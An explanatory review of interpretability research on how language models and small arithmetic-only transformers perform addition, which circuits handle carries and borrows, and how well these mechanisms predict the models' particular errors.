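# Predicting language-model arithmetic errors from identified internal mechanisms

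## How models add, what a circuit is, and what counts as predicting an error

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one piece at a time, basing each piece on the text before it. These models can do a lot of arithmetic without a calculator, but they make mistakes. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had well-known models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, add pairs of random numbers up to 100 digits long and write only the answer. All six models that worked without a code tool became less accurate as the numbers got longer.

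Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network computes its outputs by examining its weights and internal activity. They have proposed several mechanisms by which models add. Each mechanism implies particular mistakes, since the way a model handles carries should affect which problems it gets wrong. Researchers can therefore test a proposed mechanism against a model's actual wrong answers.

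### Adding from the left

School addition runs from right to left. For 147 + 255, the units column gives 7 + 5 = 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. The tens column gives 4 + 5 = 9, and the carry makes it 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds column gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 402.

The raw column sum is the sum of the operands' digits in one column, and the total column sum is the raw sum plus the carry from the right. The tens column above has a raw sum of 9 and a total sum of 10. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann express the procedure in symbols in *The Lookahead Limitation*. If a column has raw sum t and incoming carry c, its total is T = t + c, the answer's digit is the remainder when T is divided by 10, and the outgoing carry is T/10 rounded down. The units column has an incoming carry of 0, so every digit and carry can be computed in turn from right to left.

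A language model writes an answer from left to right, but the first digit can depend on the last column. In 147 + 255 = 402, the units column produces a carry, and that carry passes through the tens only because the digits there sum to 9. This is called a cascading carry. If 255 were 252, the units would produce no carry and the sum would be 399, so the first digit would be 3 instead of 4. Cascades can be much longer. In 44447 + 55555 = 100002, the leading 1 depends on the 7 + 5 in the units column. A model that writes only the answer, with no intermediate steps, has to work out the whole cascade during the computation that produces the first piece of output.

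Most sums are easier. Only ten of the hundred possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so with random digits the next column determines the incoming carry nine times out of ten, and the next two columns determine it 99 times out of 100. A crude shortcut can therefore get most additions right, which makes it hard to tell a shortcut from the real procedure by looking at correct answers.

### Numbers as tokens

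Models read and write text in pieces called tokens, and developers split numbers into tokens in different ways. Gemma-2 and Mistral use one token per digit, so they write 402 in three steps. Llama-3 has a single token for 402, so it must produce all three digits at once. For a model like Llama-3, the difficult carries are the ones that cross from one token to the next. In 111382 + 111634 = 223016, an example from Baeumel and colleagues, the first token of the answer is 223, and its final 3 depends on a carry that starts in the tens column and passes through the hundreds.

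Early tokenizers handled numbers less consistently. GPT-3's vocabulary came from merging frequent strings in text, and *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows that it had tokens for only some three-digit strings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had tokens for every string of one, two or three digits and split longer numbers into groups of three from the left. Bie and colleagues report that GPT-5 still does this, that Claude Opus 4.1's token counts fit the same scheme, and that Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3 appear to use one token per digit.

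Splitting numbers into tokens from the left can also misalign the operands with their sum. The number 8302080 becomes 830, 208, 0 and 3529456 becomes 352, 945, 6, while their sum, 11831536, becomes 118, 315, 36. The operands' first tokens count ten-thousands, but the sum's first token counts hundred-thousands. *IGC* (2025) makes the same point about Llama 3.1 8B, where which token holds a given digit, counting digits from the right, depends on the length of the number. When Singh and Strouse inserted commas, as in 8,302,080, to force splitting from the right, GPT-3.5's accuracy on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers rose from 75.6% to 97.8%. Other separators worked about as well. Some arithmetic errors therefore come from how the numbers are split and have little to do with carrying.

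### The parts of a model and the tools for studying them

The running example in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) is the prompt "226 − 68 =", which this section also uses to explain all the basic vocabulary. Llama3-8B, the main model studied in the paper, processes the prompt as four tokens: the two numbers, the minus sign and the equals sign.

At each token's position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel that every component reads from and adds its output to. At the equals sign, the stream starts as little more than a code for "=", and by the last layer it has to contain whatever is needed to produce 158.

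Attention heads move information between positions. In Llama3-8B, only a few heads matter for arithmetic, and each copies information from one position, such as the 226 or the minus sign, to the equals sign.

The other main components are the MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which work on one position at a time. Each of an MLP's many neurons adds a fixed pattern to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Nikankin and colleagues found a neuron in layer 24 that is highly active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and whose pattern favours number tokens in that range.

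Finally, the model converts the stream at the last position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score means a more probable token. To answer correctly, the model must give 158 a higher logit than 157, 168 and every other token. The neuron just described raises the logit of 158, but it also raises the logit of 157, so other neurons must separate the two.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose is responsible for a task. The arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B consists of a few attention heads and most of the MLPs. Nikankin and colleagues narrowed it to about 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%, in the middle and late layers.

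Ablation means replacing a component's activity with a neutral or substitute value to see what depends on it. Barez and colleagues distinguish ablating the circuit, which tests whether the behaviour needs it, from ablating everything else, which tests whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. Nikankin and colleagues ran the second test, replacing all activity outside the circuit with its average over arithmetic prompts and measuring the logit of the correct answer. The circuit scored 0.96 on a scale where 0 is the model with everything ablated and 1 is the intact model.

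Activation patching replaces a component's activity with its activity from a run on a different prompt. For example, while the model processes "226 − 68 =", the experimenter swaps in one component's activity from "21 + 17 =". If 38 becomes more probable and 158 less probable, that component affects the answer.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a quantity from the model's internal activity. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes to pick the answer out of 1,000 possible numbers, and the probes succeeded only at the final position, from layer 16 onward. Barez and colleagues warn that a successful probe shows that information is present but does not show that the model uses it, so testing for use still requires patching or ablation.

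### Why wrong answers separate explanations

Nikankin and colleagues found and scored their circuit only on prompts that the model answered correctly, so the 0.96 score doesn't cover the model's errors. This common practice is useful for excluding components that have nothing to do with getting sums right. But Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that an explanation of a model's behaviour should account for its particular errors too. If a proposed circuit gives the right answer where the model gives a wrong one, the circuit is missing whatever caused the error.

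A model might produce the first digit of a three-digit sum by carrying in full or by using the lookahead rule, which Baeumel and colleagues propose for pretrained models. Under the lookahead rule, the carry into a column depends only on the digits in the next column to the right. For 147 + 293, the tens digits add to 13, which produces a carry whatever the units are, so both accounts give a first digit of 4. For 147 + 231, the tens digits add to 7, which can't produce a carry, so both give 3. The accounts differ for 147 + 255. Full carrying gives 402. Under the lookahead rule, the model uses only the tens sum of 9, which could or could not lead to a carry, so it chooses at random and the answer starts with 3 half the time.

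Suppose someone tests both accounts only on sums the model got right. Full carrying fits all of them, and so does the lookahead rule, because its random guesses on the hard cases may have been right. Correct answers alone therefore can't distinguish the two accounts, however many there are. Distinguishing them requires checking whether the model's errors are concentrated in sums where the tens column adds to 9.

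A defender of full carrying can fairly reply that the model does carry properly but sometimes slips. The defender must then specify where the slips occur. If they can occur anywhere, the account predicts scattered errors, and a concentration of errors at 9 is evidence against it. If they occur mostly at 9, the defender must explain why, and the explanation will be a mechanism that can also be tested.

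Zhang and colleagues call exact reproduction of errors necessary but not sufficient for showing that an explanation is correct. An interpretability illusion, which is an explanation that passes the usual tests without describing how the model works, could in principle pass this one too.

### Four strengths of prediction

"Predicts the model's errors" can mean very different things. An account may predict, from weakest to strongest:

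1. how often the model errs;
2. on which problems it errs;
3. at which digit the answer goes wrong;
4. which wrong answer the model gives.

An error rate is the easiest thing to match, because many different mechanisms can produce the same rate. The lookahead rule implies a wrong first digit in about 5% of two-number sums with random digits, because a tenth of digit pairs add to 9 and the coin flip fails on half of those. Baeumel and colleagues get 2.6% because they treat the 19 possible column sums as equally likely, although ten pairs of digits add to 9 and only one adds to 18. Even for a simple rule, then, the predicted rate depends on an assumption about the problems. Matching the rate also doesn't guarantee matching individual errors. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted circuits to have the same overall error rate as the model, the circuits did not consistently reproduce the model's particular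 wrong answers.

Predicting which problems a model will get wrong is much riskier. The lookahead rule marks 147 + 255 as hard and 147 + 293 as easy, and it would be wrong if the model failed on problems marked easy or reliably solved those marked hard.

Singh and Strouse found a regular pattern in GPT-3.5's errors when numbers were split into tokens from the left. When the sum was longer than either operand, the model got only 8.25% of problems right. Nearly all its wrong answers had the correct length, and in every one of those the first three digits were right and the fourth, where the second token begins, was wrong. The wrong digit was close to random, with a slight preference for being off by one. An account based on this pattern would therefore predict the position of the error very well (the third strength) but be almost no help in predicting which digit the model writes there (the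 fourth).

The lookahead rule has the same limit. For 246 + 155 = 401, if the coin flip goes wrong, the rule writes 3 as the first digit. It then gets the last two digits right, because the units column (6 + 5 = 11) guarantees a carry into the tens, so its answer is 301. Baeumel and colleagues report that models tend to write 391. For 256 + 142 = 398, the rule's wrong answer is 498, while the models' typical wrong answer is 400. They suggest that after a wrong first digit, a model picks later digits that keep the total close to the true sum. That may well be right, but it is an addition to the rule made after seeing the answers. The original rule predicts which problem the model gets wrong and the wrong first digit, but not the full answer.

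The fourth strength is worth more when there are more possible wrong answers. One of the tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study has only two candidate answers, so anyone who knows that the model erred also knows what it wrote. A three-digit sum has hundreds of possible wrong answers, so a prediction is unlikely to match the model's answer by luck. This is a large part of why arithmetic is useful for testing predictions of errors.

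### Forecasts and fits

It also matters whether an account was complete before anyone looked at the errors used to test it. If it was, its predictions are forecasts, but if researchers used those errors to set any adjustable quantity in it, the result is a fit.

The lookahead rule is close to a pure forecast of which problems a model will get wrong, because Baeumel and colleagues derived it from probes of the models' internal activity and it has no parameters to tune. Any errors implied by Nikankin and colleagues' circuit would also be forecasts, because they found the circuit using only prompts that the model answered correctly.

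Bie and colleagues give a clear example of fitting an error rate. They study close carries, which are columns whose total is 9 or 10, where a small error can change whether the column carries. If a model fails at each close carry independently with probability p, it correctly solves a problem containing n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 2% and n is 15, for example, that probability is about 74%. They took problems with exactly 15 close carries and set p for each model so that the predicted error rate equalled the observed one. The two rates therefore had to match, so the match is not evidence for the formula.

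But the formula also predicts how many close carries the model gets right before its first mistake, which p was not chosen to match. The chance of exactly i successes and then a failure should be p(1 − p)^i. The observed counts often followed this curve closely, best of all for Gemma 3 27B, though several models failed less often than predicted at the last close carry. So adjusting p produced a fit at the first strength, but where the errors fall is still a real test of the formula.

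A formula that predicts errors well in addition may not do so in multiplication. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) attributes addition errors to noise in a running estimate of the carry, which makes mistakes cluster where the estimate is near a whole number. *Close enough?* (2026) tried applying the same idea to products of two-digit numbers in the model Qwen3.5-2B. With a fitted noise level of 0.13, the formula had an R² of −1.74. R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a formula that does no better than always predicting the average error rate, so this formula did considerably worse than that. This may be because carries are larger and more variable in multiplication.

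Barez and colleagues propose measuring an explanation by how much better people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs with the explanation than without it. This test is demanding for addition, because someone who has never looked inside a model can already guess that long numbers and difficult carries will cause errors. A mechanism should therefore get credit only for what it predicts beyond that guess.

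## The mistakes that need explaining

Researchers can only test a mechanism against errors that someone has collected and described. Bie and colleagues at Google collected and described addition errors in *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026). They gave each model 10,000 problems, using 100 pairs of random numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits, and asked, "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro a second time with a code-execution tool.

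The grading was lenient. It ignored commas, and if a response contained several numbers, it used the one closest to the correct sum. If the sum was 1234, even "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" counted as correct. None of the several other prompts tested gave much better results. So neither strict grading nor a poor choice of prompt is likely to explain the errors.

Most models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Accuracy fell further as the numbers got longer, though models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with code execution, because it usually calculated the sum with a short Python script. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from miscopying the result.

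### Sorting the wrong answers

Bie and colleagues sort wrong answers into three types and put the rest under "other".

A runaway error is an answer at least 50% longer than the correct one. Some of these answers ran to thousands of digits.

A misalignment error is an answer that looks like the sum of the two numbers with one of them shifted sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 = 679011. If the first number had an extra zero on the end, the sum would be 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so an answer that starts with 567900 counts as a misalignment error. The rule covers shifts of up to ten digits in either direction and requires the first six digits to match, so an answer with fewer than six digits never counts. The later digits don't have to match, because models tend to make further mistakes as they go. There are at most 20 shifted sums and about a million possible six-digit openings, so the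 chance of a match by luck is about 0.002%.

Whether an answer is a close carry error depends only on its first wrong digit from the left. That digit must be too large by 1 where the column to its right totals 9, or too small by 1 where that column totals 10. In 10 + 19 = 29, the units total 9, so an answer in the thirties is a close carry error. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units total 10, so an answer in the twenties is one. The sum 199 + 199 = 398 can't produce this error, because its units total 18 and its tens total 19.

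If an answer fits more than one type, it goes under the first that applies, in the order runaway, misalignment, close carry. The order makes little difference. Across all models, 8,081 answers fit only the misalignment rule, 9,347 fit only the close carry rule and 543 fit both.

For each model, the table shows the share of errors that are misalignment or close carry errors, and the most digits that a single number token appears to hold.

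| Model | Misalignment or close carry | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

These are shares of the errors, so a high figure doesn't mean that a model adds well. Models with similar shares can also fail in different ways. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors are close carries, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's are misalignments, so an account of carrying could at best explain Claude Opus 4.1's errors. More than a third of GPT-5's errors fit neither rule.

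Some independent evidence suggests that the two main types are different failures. Bie and colleagues counted the single-digit edits needed to correct each wrong answer on problems of 40 to 80 digits. For most models, the counts formed two clusters. Answers that needed few edits were often close carry errors, and many of those that needed a lot were misalignments. The sorting rules use only the start of an answer or its first wrong digit, so they didn't guarantee this result.

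### Why GPT-5 does better at every third length

GPT-5 is more accurate when the numbers' length is a multiple of three, especially for long numbers. Its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so a 48-digit number becomes 16 three-digit tokens, and a 49- or 50-digit number has an extra token for the one or two digits left over. GPT-5 therefore seems to make more mistakes when the last token is short.

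To check whether this holds for other models, Bie and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a series repeats at each period. They found a clear three-digit cycle in the misalignment rates of the three models with multi-digit tokens (GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1), but not in those of the other three.

The size of the shifts also fits, since the models most often misalign the numbers by the length of one full token. That is three digits for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, and one digit for the Gemini models and Gemma.

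The token boundary problem that Singh and Strouse found in GPT-3.5 can't produce this cycle by itself, because it arises when the sum has more digits than the operands. With random numbers of equal length, that happens about 60% of the time, whether or not the length is a multiple of three. The leftover token is a more plausible cause, but the evidence is a correlation across six models and doesn't show what goes wrong inside them. Longer tokens may even help overall, since the models with one token per digit tended to make more misalignment errors.

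### How small carry errors add up

Close carries are common enough to matter in any long sum. Without an incoming carry, a column totals 9 or 10 when its two digits add to 9 or 10. Of the hundred possible pairs of digits, ten add to 9 and nine add to 10, which makes 19. With an incoming carry, the digits must add to 8 or 9. Nine pairs add to 8 and ten add to 9, which again makes 19. So about 19% of columns are close carries either way, which Bie and colleagues round to 20%. The first column differs slightly because numbers don't start with 0.

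If a model's first wrong digit were in a random place and had a random wrong value, the next column would be a close carry 19% of the time, and only one of the nine possible wrong digits would then fit the rule. About 2% of errors would therefore count as close carry errors by chance. For Claude Opus 4.1 the figure is over half, so the category captures a real pattern in the model's errors. In *Close enough?*, by contrast, the small Qwen3.5 models' wrong tens digits in multiplication are mostly off by an even number.

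Under the independent-error model introduced earlier, the chance of handling all n close carries correctly is (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of failing at each one. A 50-digit problem has about 0.19 × 50 = 9.5 close carries. If p is 0.02, an illustrative value, the chance is 0.98^9.5, or a little over 82%.

The same reasoning gives the expected accuracy at any length. Each extra digit has a 19% chance of adding a close carry. If the model gets 2% of close carries wrong, each extra digit multiplies the expected accuracy by 1 − 0.19 × 0.02 = 0.9962. Accuracy is then about 93% at 20 digits and 68% at 100.

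Yann LeCun used a formula of this kind in 2023 to argue that errors compound with every token a language model writes. For addition, the independent-error model applies the formula only to the close carries, about a fifth of the columns.

The formula can't describe all the errors, because the accuracy it predicts always falls with length, while measured accuracy sometimes rises. Bie and colleagues fitted it only to problems that a model either solved or got wrong through a close carry error, so the fit excludes misalignment errors.

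The fit also provides little evidence about how models handle long cascading carries. In the earlier example 44447 + 55555 = 100002, a single carry from the units brings four columns in a row to a total of 10. A model that has correctly written the leading 1 has in effect already determined that carry, so it should be more likely to get the next few digits right than the formula implies. But fewer than one in ten random 100-digit sums contain three neighbouring columns that each have a raw sum of 9, so a model could treat long cascades very differently from isolated close carries with little effect on the fit.

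### What the outputs can't settle

Bie and colleagues examined only the models' answers, not their weights or internal activity, so their study identifies mistakes for mechanistic accounts to explain but doesn't test any of those accounts.

Their categories also combine cases that the accounts treat differently. They define close carries by the total column sum. Out of every 19 close carries, ten have a raw sum of 9 and nine have a raw sum of 8 or 10. The lookahead rule predicts errors only at a raw sum of 9. In 147 + 245 = 392, the tens digits add to 8, and the carry from the units brings the total to 9. A model that answers 492 has made a close carry error that shouldn't happen under the lookahead rule. Many such errors at raw sums of 8 and 10 would count against the rule, but the published counts don't separate them from errors at a raw sum of 9.

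The instruction "Write just the answer" restricts a model's reply but doesn't rule out hidden reasoning beforehand. Bie and colleagues describe the models they tested as frontier reasoning models but don't report a reasoning setting for any of them. Most mechanistic work on arithmetic concerns smaller models that answer immediately. An error in a hidden calculation could look the same as an error in an immediate answer but have a different cause.

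### Newer models, reasoning and tools

Companies have since replaced most of these models. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on the Number Cookbook, a benchmark with 44 combinations of task and number format. The tasks include adding, comparing, rounding and converting numbers, and the formats include integers, fractions and decimals. GPT-5.4 got exactly the right answer on 76.6% of problems with numbers of familiar length and 40.2% of problems with longer ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 82.2% and 50.0%.

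More reasoning helped Gemini 3 with the longer numbers. At its minimal thinking setting, accuracy fell from 92.5% on the familiar lengths to 63.4% on the longer ones. At the high setting, it fell only from 86.4% to 85.0%, though the model used about 21 times as many tokens per request. Ni attributes the high setting's lower accuracy on the familiar lengths to overthinking. On the longer numbers, high thinking raised accuracy by 29 percentage points for arithmetic and digit manipulation but by only 9 for tasks such as comparison and format conversion.

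This is a single-author preprint, and its averages can't be read as accuracy on addition. But they suggest that early-2026 models that did little reasoning still had trouble with long numbers.

Models also seem to have improved at multiplication. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal check updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 all scored 35 out of 35 on problems that went up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. No model was marked correct on that problem in May 2025, but the reference answer used then was wrong because JavaScript had rounded the product. Nobody reran the older models, so some of the apparent progress may come from the corrected grading.

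Written reasoning is less reliable in small models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, from successive stages of its training, on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers, with and without written steps. Only the final version gained significantly from writing out its steps, by 6.2 percentage points, and its gain was not significantly larger than the first version's. The comparison covers only problems on which the model finished both answers. The final version often failed to stop on six-digit sums, so excluding unfinished answers probably makes written reasoning look better than it would be in practice.

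Dalton also found that probes could read the carries from the model's internal activity. But when he patched in activity from a problem with the opposite carry, the model didn't give the full answer that the changed carry should have produced in any of 64 test cases. He therefore couldn't show that the model used the carry information in the way a carrying procedure would.

In a pilot test in *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) with only 20 problems per length, the even smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B used written reasoning and solved 15% of 15-digit sums and no 20-digit sums. At 20 digits, 19 of the answers reached the 1,536-token limit before giving a result, so most of these failures may not have involved a wrong carry.

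The main experiment in *Don't Train It, Write It* suggests that such errors are not inevitable. An AI agent wrote new neurons and attention heads directly into Qwen2.5-1.5B and a 0.5B version of the same model. In all ten official runs, the modified models replied with only the final number and made no errors on 100 addition problems at each length up to 30 digits. When the 1.5B model was instead fine-tuned on the same practice material, its accuracy still fell as the numbers got longer. A transformer can therefore carry exactly over 30 digits without writing out any steps, even though ordinary training had not taught these models to do it.

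## Carry circuits in small transformers trained only to add

A general-purpose language model learns arithmetic while learning to predict text, and outsiders rarely know which sums it saw in training. Some researchers have instead trained very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on only arithmetic. These models are small enough for researchers to identify the circuit that does the arithmetic, and anyone can then work through that circuit by hand to predict the model's answer to a particular sum.

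*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studies a one-layer model, with three attention heads and one MLP, that adds two five-digit numbers. Each digit is its own token. Shorter numbers get leading zeros and the answer always has six digits, so 147 + 255 becomes 00147 + 00255 = 000402. The model saw only 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible problems in training, so it can't have simply memorised the answers.

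### Five sub-tasks and three heads

Quirke and Barez began by listing what any correct method of addition has to do. The first three of their sub-tasks concern a single column, and the other two combine columns:

- Base Add adds the two digits and keeps the last digit of the result, ignoring any carry.
- Make Carry 1 checks whether the raw column sum is 10 or more.
- Make Sum 9 checks whether the raw column sum is exactly 9.
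- Use Carry 1 adds a carry that starts in the next column to the right.
- Use Sum 9 adds a carry that has to pass through a column with a raw sum of 9.

They then looked for these sub-tasks in the model. For a digit in the middle of the answer, each head attends to a different column. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, the third head does Base Add on the hundreds column and gets 3. The second head checks whether the tens column carries, adds to 9, or does neither, and here the column adds to 9. The first head checks whether the units column carries, which it does. The MLP then has to combine the three results into a 4.

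There are 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations of results, each with one correct digit. Quirke and Barez suggest that the MLP has memorised all 60 as a lookup table, but they didn't test this.

In ablation tests on sums that need no carries, replacing the first or second head's activity with its average raised the loss from 0.05 to 0.08, while doing the same to the third head raised it to 3.7. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct digit, so 0 is perfect and 3.7 corresponds to a probability of about 2.5%. An appendix numbers the heads differently and gives somewhat different figures, but there too only one head matters much for these sums.

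This is good evidence for the third head's role but not for the roles of the other two, because a sum without carries doesn't need them. Evidence for their roles comes more from which columns they attend to and from the finding that the second head affects the loss more than the first. That order makes sense because, with random digits, the next column produces a carry 45% of the time, but it sums to 9 and passes on a carry from the column beyond it only 4.5% of the time.

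Further ablations showed that the model does all its useful computation in six steps, starting at the equals sign. When Quirke and Barez disabled every head at one of these steps, by far the most common result was a single wrong digit, the one the model was about to write. So the model works out each digit more or less separately. In their pseudocode for the circuit, nothing from one digit's calculation is available to the next.

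### Where the carry gets lost

The circuit covers only the two columns to the right of the digit being written, so it can handle a carry that passes through one column whose digits sum to 9, as in 45 + 55 = 100, but not a carry that has to pass through two or more such columns.

In 77778 + 22222 = 100000, the units add to 10 and every other column adds to 9, so the carry from the units should pass through every column to the leading digit. The table applies the pseudocode to this sum, with one extra column for the leading digit. It starts from the units to make the carry easier to follow, although the model writes the leading digit first.

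| Answer digit | Raw sum of its own column | Raw sum one column to the right | Raw sum two columns to the right | Carry added | Digit written | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 10 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 10 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Thousands | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Ten-thousands | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Hundred-thousands | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

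The circuit misses the carry into the thousands digit. The three columns it covers there each add to 9, so it detects no carry and writes 9. Its complete answer is 099000.

The model itself might not output exactly that. Quirke and Barez found that it produces the first two digits of the answer somewhat differently, with more computation and a lower loss, but they couldn't determine how. If it gets those two digits right, the answer will be 109000. The circuit therefore firmly predicts only that the last four digits will be 9000 instead of 0000, which is still more specific than the lookahead rule's 50/50 prediction.

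Quirke and Barez report a low loss on sums like 45 + 55 and a high loss on sums like 445 + 555, where the circuit would lose the carry and write 000000. They don't give an error rate for these sums or list the model's wrong answers, so readers can't check from the paper whether the model makes the mistakes the circuit would.

Some of Quirke and Barez's figures seem to contradict their claim about long cascades. At the end of training, problems that involve a sum of 9 had the lowest loss of any type, below 0.001, and problems without carries had the highest, 0.021. But their example of the sum-of-9 type is 17811 + 22222, where the carry passes through only one 9, and the circuit gets that right. They also call these figures "not very informative" because some types of problem are much more common than others. They base their claim mainly on loss curves from training, which were far noisier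 for problems with a sum of 9.

The pseudocode fails whenever a column with a raw sum of 10 or more has two columns with raw sums of 9 immediately to its left. A five-digit sum has three places where this can happen, and it can't happen at two of them at once. With random digits, the probability of a failure at each place is 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.45%, so the circuit should get 1.35% of sums wrong.

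Researchers later trained a one-layer model to reproduce the original result, and it got 12,621 of a million sums wrong, or about 1.26%. This is close to the 1.35% expected from the circuit, but the match is only in how often the model errs. The comparison also assumes that the million sums were random. If they included extra cascades, as the training data did, the circuit should have failed more than 1.35% of the time.

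### Whether the failure was a forecast

It isn't clear whether Quirke and Barez predicted the failure before they observed it. In their introduction, they say they predicted it by analysis and then confirmed it by experiment. But later they report finding it in the training curves, and only after that do they describe what each head does and how this explains the failure. They had no numerical parameters to adjust, but they may already have known about the failure when they worked out the circuit.

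Quirke and Barez trained a second model from a different random starting point, with a different optimisation method and a plus sign at the start of every answer. It used the same sub-tasks as the first model and had the same weakness, handling a carry through a single 9 but not through a longer chain of 9s. This is a cleaner test and closer to a true forecast, although both models had the same architecture and task.

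The weakness probably isn't due to a shortage of cascades in the training data, since Quirke and Barez had already added extra ones. In later experiments with one-layer models, adding more cascades made training faster but didn't reduce the final loss. Going from three heads to four or five didn't help either. The extra heads may have been redundant, since two heads in Quirke and Barez's own four-head model attended to the same columns, so the additional head didn't let the model cover a longer chain. The smallest change that substantially reduced the loss was adding a second layer while keeping three heads.

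### How two-layer models settle a long carry

*Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) compares the circuit in a two-layer addition model to a full adder, the electronic component that adds two binary digits and an incoming carry. Roughly, the first layer adds the digits and detects carries, the second layer's attention moves each carry to the next position, and the final MLP adds it in.

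The comparison with electronic adders is less helpful for long cascades of carries. An electronic adder can handle these because it passes the carry from one column to the next in sequence. A two-layer transformer has too few layers to pass a carry across five columns, one column per layer, before it writes the first digit.

Later models solve this problem by starting earlier. Researchers trained 46 small transformers, nearly all with two or three layers, on addition, subtraction or both, and altered 60% of the training problems to include more difficult cases such as long cascades. Fifteen were two-layer models trained only on addition, with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Fourteen of these made at most ten mistakes in a million sums, and nine made none.

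These models sort columns into three kinds. A column with a raw sum of 10 or more always carries, one with a raw sum of 8 or less never does, and one with a raw sum of 9 carries only if it receives a carry from the right. The models can then combine neighbouring columns by keeping every definite result and replacing each undecided one with the result of the column to its right.

In the five-digit model that the researchers analysed in most detail, 77778 + 22222 would go as follows:

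1. When the model reaches the hundreds digit of the second number, it classes the hundreds column as undecided.
2. At the tens digit, it classes the tens column as undecided too.
3. At the units digit, it finds that the units carry, so the tens must carry as well.
4. At the equals sign, it extends this result through the hundreds, thousands and ten-thousands, which settles that the answer begins with 1.
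5. As it writes each of the next four digits, it adds the carry to that column's 9 and gets 0. The units give 0 directly.

The one-layer model did none of its useful work before the equals sign, so it had no resolved carry to draw on.

The five-digit model also appears to retain a mechanism from an earlier stage of training. Before writing the hundreds digit, it classifies the tens column again from the digits, and it uses the fully resolved carry only if the two results disagree. The model may have first learned a quick check that works about 90% of the time, then added a correction for the remaining cases. On its own, this check would be much like the lookahead rule.

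To check that the method is correct, the researchers wrote it as an ordinary computer program, which did a million additions without a mistake. This test couldn't show whether the models use the method, so they used activation patching on four of the models. Replacing the activity that represents a carry changed the digits that should change if the model uses the method, while matched control replacements did not. In a five-digit addition model, they disrupted everything outside the proposed circuit, and the model still added accurately.

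A model that makes no mistakes in a million sums provides no natural errors to predict. Researchers can instead create errors by patching, and use their account of the circuit to predict exactly which digit should change and what it should become. This is a demanding test of what a component does, but it can't explain natural mistakes in a model that hardly makes any.

### Borrowing

Borrows can cascade in subtraction as carries do in addition. A column borrows if its upper digit is smaller than its lower digit and doesn't borrow if the upper digit is larger. If the digits are equal, it borrows only when the column to its right does. In 503 − 208 = 295, the units column borrows and the tens digits are both 0, so the borrow passes through to the hundreds and the answer starts with 2 instead of 3. Two random digits are equal 10% of the time, as often as they add to 9, so long borrows should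 be about as common as long carries.

The same three-way sorting therefore works for borrows, and models that learned both operations used many of the same components for each. When researchers initialized a model from a trained addition model, many heads that had added digits also learned to subtract them, and components that had handled carries began to handle borrows too. One such model used 48 components inherited from an addition model. Of these, 88% took part in addition, 83% in subtractions with a positive answer and 60% in subtractions with a negative one.

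Patching could also make a model do the wrong operation. Replacing the activity that selects between addition and subtraction made a six-digit model answer subtraction problems with the correct digit of the sum 96% of the time.

They had mapped these circuits by ablating components one at a time, and another experiment showed that this method missed some important ones. When a model that did both addition and subtraction kept only the components they had identified, it still wrote the correct sign but got some digits of the subtractions wrong. The map was missing about ten heads. In the six-digit model, several of these delivered the same borrow, so removing any one had almost no effect. Restoring the missing heads brought subtraction accuracy back to at least 94%. Anyone using the original map to predict errors would have expected mistakes that the complete model doesn't make.

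The models also learned subtraction less reliably. Only two of the seven models trained purely on subtraction made ten or fewer mistakes in a million problems. Two of the six-digit models differed only in their random seed, yet one made 2 mistakes in a million and the other made 3,889. Evidently, researchers can't predict even a model's error rate from its design and training alone, and have to examine the particular model.

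### What carries over to pretrained models

Small transformers trained only on arithmetic offer close to ideal conditions for predicting errors. The researchers wrote the program that generated the training problems, so they knew how often each kind occurred. For example, an early model answered −000000 instead of +000000 when subtracting a number from itself. Such problems made up only 0.0001% of the six-digit training data, and the researchers raised their share to 0.6%. They could also test a model on a million problems and alter any part of it, and they didn't have to separate arithmetic from a language model's other abilities.

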